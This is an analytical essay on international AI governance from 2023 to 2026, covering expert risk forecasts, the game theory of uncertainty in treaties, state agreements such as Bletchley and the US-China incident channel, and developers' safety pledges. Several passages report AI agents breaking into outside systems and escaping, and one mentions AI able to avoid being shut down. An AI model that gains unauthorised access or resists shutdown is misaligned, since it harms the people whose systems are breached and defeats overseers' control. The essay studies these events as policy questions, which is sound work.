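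For most of the two years before the summer of 2026, according to Insider.gr, people who feared a catastrophe had seemed to be losing the argument. That changed after OpenAI disclosed the July break-in and other developers reported similar incidents. In September, Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, said he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

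Some groups' views can converge over the same period in which others' diverge. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers that the same people gave nine months apart about how important AI will be by 2040. The respondents included superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting world events. They rated AI's importance on a ten-point scale on which credit cards rank at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9.

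| Group | Average in summer 2025 | Average in spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| General public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

Experts, superforecasters and the public all raised their ratings. The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17, while the gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81. The scale measures importance, not danger, but if views of the danger change in the same way, elected governments may find that their advisers and voters disagree more.

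### Whether argument brings people together

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to resolve disagreement about AI risk through adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The eleven participants who were worried about AI were experts on AI and related fields, and the eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. Over eight weeks in the spring of 2023, they read background material, argued online and on video calls, and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

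In one study, a group of sceptics and a group worried about AI risk estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse from which humanity could not recover. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%, which was still more than 160 times as high as the sceptics'. Many participants said they did not change their estimates because of the arguments made during the project.

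Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The participants looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find, before 2030, AI systems that could act autonomously and avoid being shut down. A typical pair of opponents were 22.7 percentage points apart, and learning the answer would narrow that gap by only about 1.2 points on average.

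The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group thought instead of the many large animals that died out after humans reached their continents, and was more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps.

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people cannot disagree in this way if they start with the same prior beliefs and their current estimates are common knowledge. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the assumption of identical priors is doubtful in practice. The members of this group apparently started with different priors, so more discussion might not have helped much.

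In a larger tournament, reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), specialists and superforecasters had incentives to share their best arguments during four months of discussion, but again neither side materially changed the other's views. Beliefs have shifted more often in other fields. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of surveyed researchers who had worked with their opponents reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported that they had not, and 41% said it was complicated.

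How much the remaining disagreement matters depends on whether it leads people to want different policies. By the rule in *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, someone who thinks a race has a 20% chance of ending in disaster should want restraint if a disaster is more than four times as bad as winning is good. Someone who puts the chance at 0.12% should want restraint only if a disaster is more than about 830 times as bad. A race between these two would be hard to prevent. Yet many of the sceptics found their own low figures worrying, and one thought a 1% chance of most people dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

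Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates gave another reason, namely that policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Cooperation could weaken itself in this way, because people fear the danger less if they believe governments are dealing with it, and that fear was one of the reasons for dealing with it.

### Whether time does

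The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a much larger panel, with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, and plans to continue for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results. Disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the total variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest.

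Part of the disagreement is about how fast AI will progress, which can become clear over time. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of May and June 2026, experts estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. They gave one estimate assuming slow AI progress until 2030 and another assuming rapid progress. The table shows their median estimates.

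| Progress until 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

On these figures, someone who had expected slow progress and now sees rapid progress should raise their long-run estimate of the danger about fivefold.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous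 set in mathematics. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them in September 2026.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, however, finds that the median forecast for several tests was close. Forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. Their largest error was in cybersecurity, where they were 20 percentage points too low. Forecasts for 2026 have gone out of date faster. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that its author's January prediction of how long a software task AI could complete by the end of the year already looked too cautious by early March.

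These errors could divide partners. A government that relies on superforecasters and a company whose chief executive expects very fast progress will disagree about how much time is left. If Todd is right, the company's view has recently been closer to the truth. But the chief executive has commercial reasons to predict fast progress, so a government might reasonably discount the forecast.

Disagreement about what powerful AI would do has narrowed less over time. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) found that experts' economic forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less because they disagreed about when it would arrive. The same may be true of forecasts of disaster. Each new model provides evidence of how fast AI is improving, but a forecast of catastrophe can be confirmed only when it is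 too late to act on it.

Surveys show that researchers have grown more concerned on average but still disagree widely. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a survey that the research group AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, up from 5% in 2023. About half gave less than 10%, and about a quarter gave 25% or more. Only a tenth of those invited replied, and employees of frontier developers were probably underrepresented because their companies now publish less research.

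More recent surveys are smaller. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). About 22% thought that AGI already existed, and 52% thought it would need a fundamental breakthrough. About 30% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would become a major risk to humanity within five years, and 8% did not find it plausible at all. In a survey reported in Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026), more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

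Individuals also change their minds slowly. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants a second time about the importance of AI, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier answer. They answered in April and May 2026, before the summer's break-ins and the main results in mathematics, so the next round will be a better test.

### When ignorance helps

Even if argument and time brought partners closer to the truth, cooperation might not become easier. The political scientist Oran Young argued in the late 1980s that states reach agreement more readily behind a "veil of uncertainty", when they cannot tell how a set of rules will affect them individually. He took the phrase from the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan. They had noted that people who choose general and lasting rules cannot foresee their own future position, so they have a reason to choose rules that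 are fair to everyone.

Suppose two equally advanced states train AI with different methods, and one of the methods is dangerous, but nobody knows which. Banning the dangerous method would be worth 6 to each state because it would prevent a disaster, but the state that had to abandon its method would also lose 10. One state would therefore gain 6 overall and the other would lose 4.

| | State A | State B |
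|---|---|---|
| Before they know whose method is dangerous | 1 | 1 |
| After they learn that it is B's | 6 | −4 |

Before the research is finished, each state has an even chance of either result and expects a gain of 1 on average, so both will sign. Once they know that B's method is the dangerous one, B will refuse. A could persuade B to sign by paying it 5, which would leave each with 1, but rivals may find it hard to agree on such a payment or to trust that it will be made.

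Seong-lin Na and Hyun Song Shin formalized the idea in a 1998 paper, *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*. In their model, three countries do better if they negotiate before they learn how the benefits of an agreement will be divided among them. Charles Kolstad and Alistair Ulph later studied several ways countries might learn about environmental damage before deciding whether to join a treaty. They found that learning often reduces the total benefit the countries can expect.

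The veil makes an agreement easier to sign but does not make it last. In the example, B will want to leave as soon as it learns that its method is the dangerous one, since staying leaves it 4 worse off. The states could prevent this by agreeing at the start that whichever keeps its method will pay the other 5. Both would accept this while neither knows whose method is dangerous, much as people buy insurance before they know whose house will burn down.

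The United States and China already know who is ahead, so they can largely tell which of them a simple freeze on capabilities would favor. They know less about which training methods will turn out to be dangerous, or who will be leading in ten years. Rules on these matters may be easier to agree on now than later, when each country will have a better idea of whom they favor.

### When ignorance hurts

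Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg found that another kind of uncertainty can destroy cooperation. In *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), they had 400 students play a game about avoiding a disaster in groups of ten. Each student had ten chips worth €0.10 each and ten worth €1 each, and could keep them or contribute them. Each contributed chip paid €0.05 to every member of the group, but if the group contributed too few chips, every member lost a large sum. Before choosing, the students could propose a target for the group and make non-binding pledges.

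The four treatments, with ten groups in each, differed in what the students knew.

| Treatment | Chips needed to avoid disaster | Loss per student in a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Everything known | 150 | €15 |
| Uncertain loss | 150 | €10 to €20 |
| Uncertain threshold | 100 to 200 | €15 |
| Both uncertain | 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 |

Most groups that knew the threshold reached it, and uncertainty about the loss made little difference. Groups that were uncertain about the threshold contributed less than they had pledged, on average fewer than 100 chips, which was too few to reach even the lowest possible threshold.

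The reason is that uncertainty about the threshold reduces what one more chip can achieve. If the threshold is known to be 150 and every student gives 15 chips, each gives up €6. A student who gave nothing would save the €6 but cause a certain loss of €15, so each student prefers to contribute if the others do, as in a stag hunt. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each chip beyond the hundredth lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the student who gives it. With the €0.05 payment, the chip returns €0.20 to that student but costs €1. It is worth €2 to the group as a whole, so the students are back in a prisoner's dilemma.

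By the same arithmetic, giving the last expensive chip pays off only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg tested narrower ranges in a second paper, *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014). They found a sharp dividing line, below which groups often avoided the disaster and above which they almost always failed. Research that narrows the range but leaves it above that line may therefore do little for cooperation.

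Proposed limits on AI training still differ by a factor of a hundred or more, partly because nobody knows at what level of capability the danger becomes acute. Each developer can tell itself that one slightly larger model adds very little to the risk, while it keeps all the profit from that model. The comparison with the experiment is imperfect, because students who contribute chips can make up for one another's shortfalls, whereas a developer that races may cause a disaster however much the others hold back. The students also played for small sums and did not have the repeated contact that lets rivals punish cheating.

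Young's argument and the experiments are compatible because they concern ignorance of different things. In Young's argument, states do not know who will lose from an agreement, so each has a reason to make it fair. In the experiments, the students knew they were all in the same position but not how much restraint would be enough, so none could be sure their own contribution was needed. Making the loss uncertain had little effect because it still averaged €15. News that changed the average could matter much more because it would change the perceived stakes.

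Whether learning more helps cooperation therefore depends on what the partners learn. Evidence about the point at which AI becomes uncontrollable should help, but the same discovery can also show which partner will have to give up the most, which should hurt. Suppose researchers prove that models above a certain size cannot be controlled, just as A is about to train a model slightly above that size and B is still far below it. Both partners now know where the danger begins, but A also knows that it will make nearly all of the sacrifices the limit requires. A would have been more willing to accept a rule based on the result before anyone knew what the result would be.

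## Agreements between states since 2023

Governments' public concern about advanced AI rose in 2023, faded in 2025 and rose again in 2026. The agreements they made in those years can therefore show what kinds of cooperation last when official views of the risk change. None of these agreements limits how fast a major power may develop AI, so the evidence is mostly about declarations, joint testing and talks.

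### The Bletchley Declaration

In November 2023 Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed on a declaration together with the European Union. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, says that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", through deliberate misuse or because their makers could not control them as intended. The signatories were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they admitted that nobody fully understood what the models could do.

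The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 agreed on some possible causes of harm from AI, but did not say how likely the harm was or when it might happen. They also left open how much it was worth to develop advanced AI first and what would count as a safe system. They made modest commitments to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop their own national policies, which could differ, and meet again in 2024. A government that thought a catastrophe very unlikely could sign without changing any of its plans.

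On the second day a smaller group, made up of ten countries, the European Union and the leading Western AI companies, supported a more practical measure. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), they backed government tests of new models before and after release. The governments planned to share the results with other countries where the models would be used, if they could do so safely. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute to carry out such tests. China did not take part in this session, so even when concern was high, cooperation that involved access to models was confined to countries that already trusted one another.

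### The Paris summit

A summit in Seoul in May 2024 continued the work begun at Bletchley, but France renamed the next one, in February 2025, the AI Action Summit and focused it mainly on investment. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, reports that companies had to present their safety plans in hotels around the city. The international scientific report on AI safety, commissioned at Bletchley, was given a back room. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the delegates that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

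The United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement. Many observers partly attributed the American refusal to the statement's language on diversity and inclusion. RUSI also cites a report in The Times that American officials had insisted that the statement not mention existential risk, the environment or the United Nations. Britain complained that the statement was unclear about global governance and avoided the harder questions of national security.

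Britain's refusal to sign the statement is difficult to interpret. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* suggests that Britain may have wanted to defend what it had started at Bletchley. mitk.am's *Թրամփի պատճառով Բերնհեմի՝ արհեստական բանականության (ԱԲ) ոլորտին առնչվող ծրագրերն արդեն իսկ խաթարվել* (2026) gives a less flattering explanation, that Britain tends to follow the United States in deciding which international agreements to stay out of. The statement contained no firm commitments, so Britain would have had to do almost nothing to comply, but signing such a statement can still be politically difficult.

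### The safety institutes and their network

After the Paris summit, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the institute announced that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kraus (2025) concedes in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that the change was arguably cosmetic in part. The United States went further, turning its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and giving it the additional task of guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

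The United States had announced an international network of such institutes in late 2024, with members including Australia, France and the European Union. Kraus reports that in August 2025, after the renaming, several institutes were still testing for AI threats together, and that the British and Canadian ones had signed a memorandum of understanding. Joint work probably continued because a government that has lost interest in "AI safety" still wants to know whether a model can help someone break into a power station.

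In September 2026, at a time when officials were more worried about AI, the White House told OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until American testers had confirmed that the models posed no threat to American systems, according to mitk.am. The institute normally had privileged access. ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026) reports that in the same week Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, praised the institute's work "side by side" with the United States.

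If the White House's stated reason was the real one, greater fear made this kind of cooperation harder. A government that sees a new model as a potential weapon has reason to test it, but also to keep it from others, including allies. Joint testing would then be easiest when models seem dangerous enough to test but not too dangerous to share.

### From the summits to the G20

The first RUSI commentary advised against steering the next summit, in India, back towards Bletchley's aims. It argued that extreme risks needed a separate, narrower process that the United States might accept. By 2026 Britain itself had turned to the G20, the group of large economies that it will chair in 2027.

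The American government stayed away from the G20's Johannesburg summit in November 2025 and declined to join its declaration, which treated AI largely as a matter of fair development, according to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*. In September 2026, with the United States in the chair, all the members, including China and Russia, endorsed the group's "Carolina Principles". Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* describes the principles as non-binding. They discourage new regulatory bodies for AI and ask governments to consider the downsides of delaying a useful product. The endorsement suggests that rival states can agree on AI when the agreement asks them to restrain their regulators instead of their developers.

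That same month Finland and Norway brought a declaration on frontier AI safety to the United Nations General Assembly. It called for human control and proposed a system of global oversight, and 22 countries backed it, according to mitk.am. They included Australia, whose prime minister had just told the Assembly that OpenAI's agents had broken into the website of his country's public health insurance scheme. Neither the United States nor Britain joined. A person familiar with the British government's thinking said the government feared that signing formal agreements at this stage would alienate the White House.

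UK Prime Minister Burnham wants the G20 to adopt an AI "compact" at its summit in November 2027. On 30 November 2026 he quoted a letter in which the AI Security Institute said it believed, with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them. Head Topics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, seeks G20 accord* (2026) reports that his principles include independent verification of AI development. He needs the support of both the United States and China. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which summarises an analysis by Politico, reports that few people knew what form the compact would take.

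### The first talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have mostly dealt with each other outside these forums. Their officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The talks went badly, according to four attendees interviewed for the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly moved on to export controls. Jake Sullivan, the American national security adviser at the time, later said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as a trap.

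Six months later, just after Trump's election victory, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* notes that both governments included the point in their written accounts. Both sides could accept this without believing in runaway AI, since there are many other reasons not to let a machine start a nuclear war. The promise also probably required little change, because neither government seems to have been planning to let AI make the decision.

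The talks then stopped. Sullivan urged Trump's team to continue the talks but found them uninterested. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, Xi listed AI among the subjects on which their countries could work together. According to The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in 'Truly Great Meeting'* (2025), it was unclear how the White House had responded.

### The return to talks in 2026

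American policy changed after Anthropic disclosed what its Mythos model could do. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm about the model in Washington and Beijing had led to quiet discussions of an emergency channel. At the presidents' Beijing summit in May, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, promised a "protocol" to keep such models away from non-state actors. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that, according to China's foreign ministry, the leaders agreed to launch a dialogue between their governments. According to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, they did not formalise the idea at that point.

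By September, the United States and China had new reasons both to talk about AI and to disagree over it. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. On 8 September, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models. China denied the accusation. On 20 September, Bessent announced that the United States had proposed a system for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

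In Washington later that week, the presidents approved a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the Chinese account in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) agree on these points, and both describe a dialogue on risks and benefits that would continue in November. But InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the White House gave no starting date for the channel. The White House also did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

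Trump and Xi viewed the danger of AI differently. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* contrasts Trump, who had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, with Xi, who said it must develop under human control. Trump ruled out "putting on brakes" that week. CBS News reported that he added that China wanted to stop American progress and that a country in the lead does not "open it up".

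States can refuse to slow AI development and still run a channel for reporting incidents, because warnings don't slow anyone's development. A refusal to share information is a bigger obstacle, because a useful warning about an escaped AI agent has to include something about what the agent can do and how it got out. A state that leads in AI wants to keep that kind of information secret.

### Whether the channel operates

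In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said the channel would first need each government to require its own companies to report serious incidents, which American state laws and Chinese guidance already do in part. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be for one to notify the other, and they would probably need technical staff for the job. Triolo thought the channel could remain useful in tense periods if the two sides found a way to protect sensitive information.

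The threshold for a warning will be hard to set. Triolo expected a warning whenever an AI agent gained unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An American agent that gained unauthorised access to a Chinese university's server but did no damage would require a warning under Triolo's threshold, but probably not under Chan's.

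On 10 November, Bessent still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). By early December, neither government seems to have announced that the channel was working. The agreement is therefore not yet evidence that either side would use the channel in a crisis.

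### The understanding at Shenzhen

Bessent had also expected the November talks to include an exchange of methods for testing models before release. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the main result he reported, on the television channel CNBC, was their agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

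The Chinese version is more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency's account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that China's foreign ministry did not mention specific limits on military systems. The 2024 nuclear statement was narrower, but each government had put it in writing.

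Without a written text, the two sides may disagree about what they promised. Bessent's wording could allow a commander to approve an operation as a whole, or it could require the commander to confirm each strike. Centrum.cz raises this question, and neither government has answered it. The Diplomat wrote in 2025 that several informal deals between the two countries had already failed that year because they disagreed about the terms.

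Bessent's claim that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" is doubtful. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries, and waiting for a human to approve each decision takes time. The promise is easy to keep while machines cannot be trusted to run an operation alone. If they become good enough to win battles that slower human commanders would lose, keeping the promise will mean giving up a military advantage, and each side will have to guess whether the other is still keeping it.

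The United States and China continued to compete around the time of the talks. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips rented in foreign data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations" after the trip, and also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins".

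### Which arrangements lasted

The table gives each arrangement's position in early December 2026.

| Arrangement | What it asked | Belief behind it | What changed | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Study the risks together and meet again | Frontier AI could do catastrophic harm | France and the United States turned to growth | Paris abandoned its focus, and Britain now looks to the G20 |
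| Safety institutes and their network (2023–24) | Test models and share results | Governments need their own evidence of danger | New missions in 2025, then American fears about sharing models | Joint tests outlasted the renaming, but Britain has to wait for some models |
| Biden–Xi nuclear statement (2024) | Keep humans in charge of nuclear decisions | Machines should not start a nuclear war | A new American president | It remains on record, with no means of checking it |
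| Paris statement (2025) | No firm commitments | AI is mainly an opportunity | Bletchley's consensus had already weakened | The United States and Britain refused to sign |
| Carolina Principles (2026) | Regulate lightly | Delay and heavy rules are costly | The United States took the G20 chair | All members backed them, and leaders are due to adopt them in December |
| Declaration of 22 countries (2026) | Human control and global oversight | Frontier AI needs oversight across borders | AI agents had broken into outside systems | It lacks the United States and Britain |
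| US–China dialogue (2026) | Discuss risks and benefits | Both countries are vulnerable to powerful models | Mythos revived American interest | The presidents discussed AI again in November |
| US–China incident channel (2026) | Warn the other side of serious incidents | An accident could look like an attack | Break-ins showed that agents can escape | Agreed, but apparently not yet working |
| Shenzhen military understanding (2026) | Involve humans in major military actions | Machines should not start major operations | The leaders went beyond nuclear weapons | Only the American side has described it in these terms |

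There is a good theoretical reason to expect low-cost, technical arrangements with few commitments to last, and to expect states never to reach costly ones. Suppose an AI incident between two countries would cost each of them 100, and either a warning channel or a limit on development would halve that loss. If the channel costs each country 0.1 a year, it is worth having as long as the yearly chance of an incident is above 0.2%. If the limit costs each country 10 a year, the chance has to be above 20%. A government whose estimate fell from 25% to 5% would drop the limit and keep the channel.

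The second half of the claim fits the record, since neither the United States nor China has agreed to slow AI development. But this is weaker evidence than it looks, because states choose which agreements to negotiate, as Downs and colleagues argued about arms control. A demanding agreement that nobody has signed cannot show whether such agreements would last.

Cooperation that is technical or requires little of states has only sometimes lasted. Joint testing survived the loss of interest in 2025, as did the nuclear statement, at least formally. But the Geneva talks, which required equally little, lapsed for two years. The Paris statement required nothing, yet the governments of the two countries that had led the work on testing did not support it. The White House restricted the British institute's access to American models once the models looked more dangerous, even though that access was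 technical and required little.

Some institutions survived by changing. The American institute still exists, but one of its tasks is now to resist foreign rules. It would count as a success in a tally of surviving institutions, but perhaps not to someone who cared about its original purpose.

Whether an agreement lasted seems to have depended more on how useful it was than on how little it demanded of governments. Testing lasted where each government wanted the results for its own security, even if it expected no catastrophe. The summits depended more on a shared belief that frontier AI was an urgent danger, and when that belief weakened, the participants turned to other topics. If so, the incident channel is fairly likely to last, because both governments could use its warnings even if they fear different things. The Shenzhen understanding is less likely to last, because its usefulness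 to each side depends on what the other side's commanders do in secret.

### Other explanations

New leaders are a simpler explanation for the decline of 2025 than changing views of the risk, which the account so far has assumed were the cause. Kraus attributes much of the decline to Trump's return, and points out that in his first term Trump also left, or moved to leave, the Paris climate agreement, the World Health Organization and several other bodies. A president who distrusts international agreements in general may leave one on AI without having any opinion about AI risk.

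But Kraus also shows that the shift began earlier. In late 2023, a year before Trump's election, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding European rules for general-purpose models, although it had proposed such rules eighteen months before. During those eighteen months, investors put €105 million into Mistral, a French AI company co-founded by Cédric O, a former minister. A change of president also cannot explain the American return to talks in 2026, since Trump was in office throughout.

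Trade bargaining fits the events of 2026 better. Bessent, who led the American side, is a finance minister, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the September discussions of AI as part of consultations on economics and trade. The summit that approved the channel also produced tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction, a Chinese promise to buy American coal and a two-month extension of the trade truce. An incident channel is easy to announce when two leaders want to show progress. If showing progress was its main purpose, the channel could disappear in the next trade dispute, whatever either government thinks about AI.

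The timing suggests that trade alone does not explain the talks. Xi had already proposed cooperation on AI at the October 2025 trade summit, but little followed until Mythos appeared. Better trade relations may have made the talks possible, while alarm about hacking gave the two governments something specific to discuss. If the channel outlasted a collapse of the truce, that would be good evidence that shared danger matters.

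It may also be too early to expect agreements that require major sacrifices. The ozone agreements, too, began with little more than a promise of joint research. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that even a modest agreement in November could become a foundation for more. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, was less hopeful. He thought September's limited results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow, partly because China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up.

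Patient negotiation helps only if governments stay worried throughout. Official concern first rose in early 2023 and had faded about two years later, by February 2025. Burnham hopes to conclude his compact in November 2027, a year and a half after Mythos led the United States to return to negotiations. The present concern would have to last almost as long as the first just for the leaders to sign the compact.

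## Pledges by developers since 2023

AI developers have made safety promises to the public, to two American presidents and at a summit in Seoul. A company can usually change its own promises without asking anyone, whereas a state that leaves an agreement has to answer to its partners. Competition for customers, investors and staff also puts developers' pledges under more constant pressure than most agreements between governments face.

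### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect their model weights and reward outsiders who found flaws. They also promised to help people recognise AI-made content, publish what their models could and could not do, study the risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change. They intended to keep these commitments until regulation covered the same issues.

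In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. A company got a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that the answer was yes.

OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was 54%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, all at least 60%.

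The companies scored lowest on their commitment to protect model weights, averaging 17%. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero on this commitment. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI got any points.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company that guards its weights well but keeps its methods secret gets a zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything. The 17% is therefore good evidence that outsiders could not check this commitment, but weak evidence that security was poor.

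High scores are hard to interpret too. OpenAI hired outside experts to attack GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House to do such testing. It would earn points for testing even if the promise had changed nothing. Downs and colleagues found the same problem in treaties, where high compliance may only show that the promises were easy to keep.

A change in the commitments' wording also affected who had to keep them. The July version covered only models more powerful than the industry's current best, so a company behind the leaders could release a model far more powerful than its previous one and still be exempt. The September version removed that exemption by covering any model more powerful than the company's own best.

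Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody cancelled the companies' commitments. The commitments had no penalties or monitoring system, so a signatory that lost interest had little reason to withdraw publicly.

### The Seoul promises and Anthropic's change of policy

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework for handling severe risks before the next summit. The framework had to define thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

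This was a much more demanding promise than any made to the White House, but each company would set its own thresholds and decide whether a model had crossed them. A company that came to think the danger was smaller could therefore continue without breaking the promise. The research organisation METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks in 2025.

Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

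Anthropic (2026) replaced the policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the new version dropped the pledge to pause in favour of more flexible responses. Anthropic would publish a roadmap of its safety plans, and outsiders would review its risk reports. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that the company would no longer stop developing a model it considered dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one.

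Anthropic justified the change by pointing to competition, not by saying that AI had become less dangerous. In its policy document, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

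The old policy also relied on somebody recognising when a model had become too dangerous. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that the policy had not produced agreement about how dangerous particular models were, especially in biology. A promise to stop at a threshold is hard to keep or enforce when nobody can tell where the threshold is.

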